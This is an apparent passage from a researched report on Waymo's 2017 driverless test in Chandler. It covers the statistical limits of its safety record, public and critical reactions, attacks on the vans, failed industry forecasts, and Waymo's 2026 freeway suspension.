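The driverless vans had no fatal crash in 65,000 miles, but so few miles are almost no evidence about the risk of death. If fatal crashes happen at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

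For the driverless vans, the upper bound is 3/65,000, or one fatal crash per 21,700 miles. That is about 4,600 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.25 for human drivers in the United States, based on Templeton's rough estimate of one fatal crash every 80 million miles. The driverless record therefore could not rule out a rate about 3,700 times the human one. The vans were almost certainly nowhere near that dangerous, but they drove too few miles to show it. Deaths are rare per mile, even though Waymo counted 36,560 on US roads in 2018.

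Waymo would have needed about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with the same confidence, that its vans had fatal crashes less often than human drivers. At the average pace of 2019 and 2020, that would have taken more than 6,000 years. (Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles.) A fair test would also need the human fatal crash rate for similar driving, because the national figure includes freeways, country roads and bad weather, which the vans avoided.

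The single collision is also weak evidence of the true collision rate. One collision in 65,000 miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million. Templeton estimates that human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, which is well inside that range.

The miles with safety drivers are more informative, provided that the simulations are roughly right. There were no severe collisions, real or simulated, in 6.1 million miles, so the upper bound on their rate is about one per 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues wrote that this mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not to draw meaningful conclusions about severe ones. Waymo still relied on further simulation and closed-track tests to judge the risk of severe collisions.

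## How was the announcement received, and how did the forecasts around it turn out?

Industry analysts responded most warmly to the test. Michael Ramsey, research director at the consultancy Gartner, told Said that it was "akin to stepping on the moon". He thought that driving at higher speeds with nobody at the wheel took Waymo past research and "straight into the commercialization stage".

Chandler's officials were also pleased. Mayor Jay Tibshraeny called the work "groundbreaking" and predicted safer roads and more freedom for people who cannot drive. Hawkins reports in *Waymo is first to put fully self-driving cars on US roads* that the mayor's statement came through Waymo. A city spokesman told Said that no resident had complained about the vans.

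The objections came from consumer groups. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit, told Bigelow that Krafcik was asking for trust while he "uses public roads as a private laboratory". Simpson argued that Waymo's own reports to California showed its cars still needed a person watching them. According to Consumer Reports, safety drivers took control 124 times in nearly 636,000 miles in 2016, or about once every 5,100 miles.

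That figure is weak evidence that the vans weren't ready. Safety drivers often take over when the software would have handled the situation, and the rate had fallen by three quarters in a year. But Arizona required no such reports, so nobody outside Waymo had a more recent figure for the vans in Chandler.

The better criticism came from William Wallace, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports. He pointed out that no independent party had verified Waymo's judgment that the vans were safe enough, and asked Waymo to share its data with the public, the states and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Waymo published its first detailed collision record for Phoenix three years later. In the meantime, the public had statements like that of Dmitri Dolgov, by then Waymo's head of engineering, who told Bigelow that the vans "can handle any situation, no matter how challenging". The reports of trouble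 with left turns came nine months later.

### Fear and hostility

In January 2017 the motoring association AAA (2017) surveyed 1,012 adults and found that about three quarters of drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, while 19% would trust the vehicle. Just over half would feel less safe sharing the road with one. Krafcik called this "a reasonable starting place".

The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars fell from 78% in that survey to 63% in December 2017, a month after the Lisbon speech. It rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so the December drop can't be credited to Waymo.

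Some Chandler residents attacked Waymo's vans. A police detective told KTAR News that there had been at least 21 attacks since 2017 (*Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area*, 2019). People threw rocks, and one man slashed a tyre while a van was stopped at a junction. Another man pointed a revolver at a van and its safety driver. He told police that he "despises" driverless cars and mentioned Herzberg's death, according to a New York Times report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

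The vans in these incidents had safety drivers. Ryan Randazzo, who covered the attacks for The Arizona Republic, said in KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019) that the drivers had to take control each time, which he considered dangerous in itself. He thought most attackers were reacting to the testing in general rather than to anything a van had done on the road. Other residents called the police because vans with cameras kept circling their streets or parking outside their homes.

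Police warned Erik O'Polka after several reports that the driver of his Jeep had tried to run vans off the road, once by driving at one head-on. He and his wife said the trouble began when a van nearly hit their ten-year-old son in a cul-de-sac. His wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to join a "beta test", a comparison to unfinished software that Consumer Watchdog had also made in November 2017.

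Waymo answered that the attacks affected a small fraction of the 25,000 miles its vans drove in Arizona each day. That fraction gives some idea of the danger to a van, but little idea of how many residents objected. Safety drivers told police that the company preferred not to prosecute. Waymo denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. After a drunk man stood in front of a van in August 2018, the employee inside told police that Waymo would rather stop sending vehicles to the area.

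### Waymo's own promises

In November 2017 Waymo said that early riders would get driverless trips "over the next few months". It kept this promise on a small scale by March 2018.

Waymo next promised that a public driverless service would open in 2018. It had not given this date in the Lisbon announcement, which Said and Consumer Reports both noted had no firm timetable. Waymo One opened in December 2018, but with safety drivers. The driverless service opened to all its customers on 8 October 2020, about 21 months late.

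Expectations inside the company were higher still. In August 2021 Autoblog reported that a person hired in 2017 had heard that Waymo's fleets would reach nine cities within 18 months. Staff often said they had solved "99% of the problem". Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and 11 by April 2026, so it passed nine about seven years late.

The plans for vehicle orders have turned out worse. In 2018 Waymo arranged to convert up to 20,000 Jaguars and then said it would add more than 60,000 Pacificas. "There's not a lot in assembly," Krafcik said that year, but engineers had to take each vehicle apart and rebuild it by hand, and one misplaced wire could delay them by days. Waymo told Autoblog that the agreements were "fluid and subject to change". In February 2026 its fleet was a little over 3,000 vehicles, about 4% of the number in those plans.

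### The rest of the industry

Many others in the industry shared Waymo's optimism, and most of the industry's forecasts came before the Chandler test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks scores his own and other people's predictions every January (*Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). One of his lists shows 20 forecasts about driverless cars, most of them from executives, as they stood on 27 March 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 of them had fallen due, and Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true. His standard is strict, because he does not count a car that gets remote help as self-driving.

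The best-known forecasts do badly even when judged more generously. In the table, "late" means that roughly what the forecaster promised arrived after the deadline.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, September 2012 | Ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years | Met with safety drivers (April 2017), late without them |
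| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015 | His team aimed to spare his 11-year-old son from needing a driving licence four and a half years later | Failed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla in 2018, with regulators' approval by 2021 | Failed on both dates, according to the Los Angeles Times |
| Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Failed |
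| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Failed |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors, November 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Late and smaller, then closed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Failed |

Urmson's remark was more a goal for his team than a forecast, but it shows how close he thought the technology was. In early 2020, a few months after his deadline, only about 400 early riders around Phoenix could request a driverless van.

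Ford came closest through Argo AI, a company it backed. In 2021, Argo was preparing to charge for rides in Miami and Austin with a person behind the wheel. Cruise did run a regular driverless service in San Francisco. GM suspended it in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and disbanded it in December 2024. Brooks (2021) counted none of Musk's million robotaxis in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*.

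Hawkins wrote in November 2017 that most companies planned to keep safety drivers behind the wheel until 2020 at the earliest. This less famous forecast held up well. Cruise began testing in San Francisco without a safety driver behind the wheel in December 2020, and it still kept an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car.

### A sceptic's dated predictions

Brooks made his own predictions on 1 January 2018, eight weeks after the Lisbon speech. He wrote in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He therefore gave most of his dates as "no earlier than".

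His date for a first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, was 2022 according to his 2021 scorecard but 2021 according to the 2026 ones. He expected such services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He expected a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, like an ordinary taxi, no earlier than 2032.

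The two predictions about numbers of cities look correct. Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025. In his latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks declared the 50-city prediction safe 18 months early, since Waymo would have to increase its number of cities fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He now counts services with remote helpers towards the 50, which makes the prediction easier to prove wrong.

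Brooks was less accurate about when the first services would arrive. He refused to count Waymo's October 2020 service because it had remote overseers and Waymo would not say how many cars each one watched. If remote advice doesn't count as driving, Waymo beat his date by about three or fifteen months, depending on which table is right and whether the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city. His prediction for 2032 was more clearly wrong. In January 2025, he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, eight years early, but objected that people still helped the cars and that the service was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped.

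A "no earlier than" forecast is also easier to get right, because it is wrong only if something happens before the date given. Brooks's forecasts would all have been correct even if driverless taxis had never arrived. Still, his dates were a much better guide to the years up to 2025 than those of the companies building the cars.

### Why one driverless trip proved so little

Bigelow's article on the Chandler vans declared that "the self-driving era has begun". Ramsey's remark about commercialization rested on the same inference, that the hard part is over once a van can drive itself with nobody at the wheel. But a service depends on how rarely the system fails, which a first successful trip doesn't show.

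If 99% of trips go smoothly, a single demonstration will almost certainly look perfect, and ten in a row will all succeed about 90% of the time. Waymo gave 50 to 200 driverless rides a week in early 2020, so a 1% failure rate would have meant one or two bad trips a week, which staff could handle one by one. At half a million rides a week, it would mean 5,000 bad trips. The failure rate has to fall as fast as the service grows just to keep the number of incidents level.

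In May 2021, a Waymo car carrying Joel Johnson, a customer who filmed his rides, came to a row of traffic cones on a busy road in suburban Phoenix. It blocked traffic for 14 minutes, mostly without moving. When a Waymo technician approached, the car moved away. Johnson remained a fan and told Autoblog that the car handled "pretty much everything" else.

Some problems appear only at scale, so a few vans in Chandler could not have exposed them. For example, Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. When a power cut darkened large parts of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said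 it had set up these checks during its early deployment and was now changing them to suit its size.

Brooks has since described the general mistake as confusing time scales. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he separates the years it takes to get a solid demonstration from the decades it can take to deploy a machine widely. In 1987 he heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's on Highway 101. Waymo's history has a similar gap. Waymo opened its driverless service to all Waymo One customers almost five years after Steve Mahan's ride in Austin, and took another five to operate in more than a handful of cities.

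### Late, but not wrong?

Ramsey returned to his comparison in 2021. "We got to the moon, and it's like, now what?" he told Autoblog. "We can't do anything with this moon." Waymo still had no robotaxi service outside the Phoenix area. Krafcik had left that April, and several other executives had also left, some frustrated by the slow progress.

This second verdict proved less accurate than the first. Waymo had driven 74,000 driverless miles by September 2020. It passed one million in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, and reached 170.7 million by December 2025. The total doubled every seven or eight months between the first two dates and about every five months between the last two. Waymo gave "tens of thousands" of driverless rides from the autumn of 2020 to August 2021, and by April 2026 it was giving about that many every day.

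The optimists' best defence is that the technology did arrive, only later than they said. This works for Waymo, whose driverless service was less than two years late, but not for Lyft's or Ford's forecasts, because another company's success did not fulfil their plans. Even a delay of a few years matters to anyone who has to make decisions based on a forecast date. Uber once saw self-driving cars as its route to profit, but in December 2020 it stopped developing them itself and handed its self-driving division and $400 million to another developer, Aurora, in return for a minority stake.

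### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo planned to reach one million paid rides a week, about twice April's figure.

By then, regulators were paying much closer attention than Arizona had in 2017. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* also counts six recalls, over problems including driving into flooded roads and behaviour around stopped school buses. The sixth, over freeway construction zones, covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA (2026).

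Waymo's most visible setback has been on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026, after cars drove into closed construction lanes. One passenger posted that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo replied that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

The problem recurred after the rides resumed. On 5 November three driverless cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents and that the cars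 hit nothing.

Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere on the same day. Only the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), though Technopolis News describes the pause as covering all 15 cities. Service on city streets continued. California's ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. In mid-November, the company would not say when its freeway rides might return. It was still testing on freeways, with safety drivers behind the wheel.
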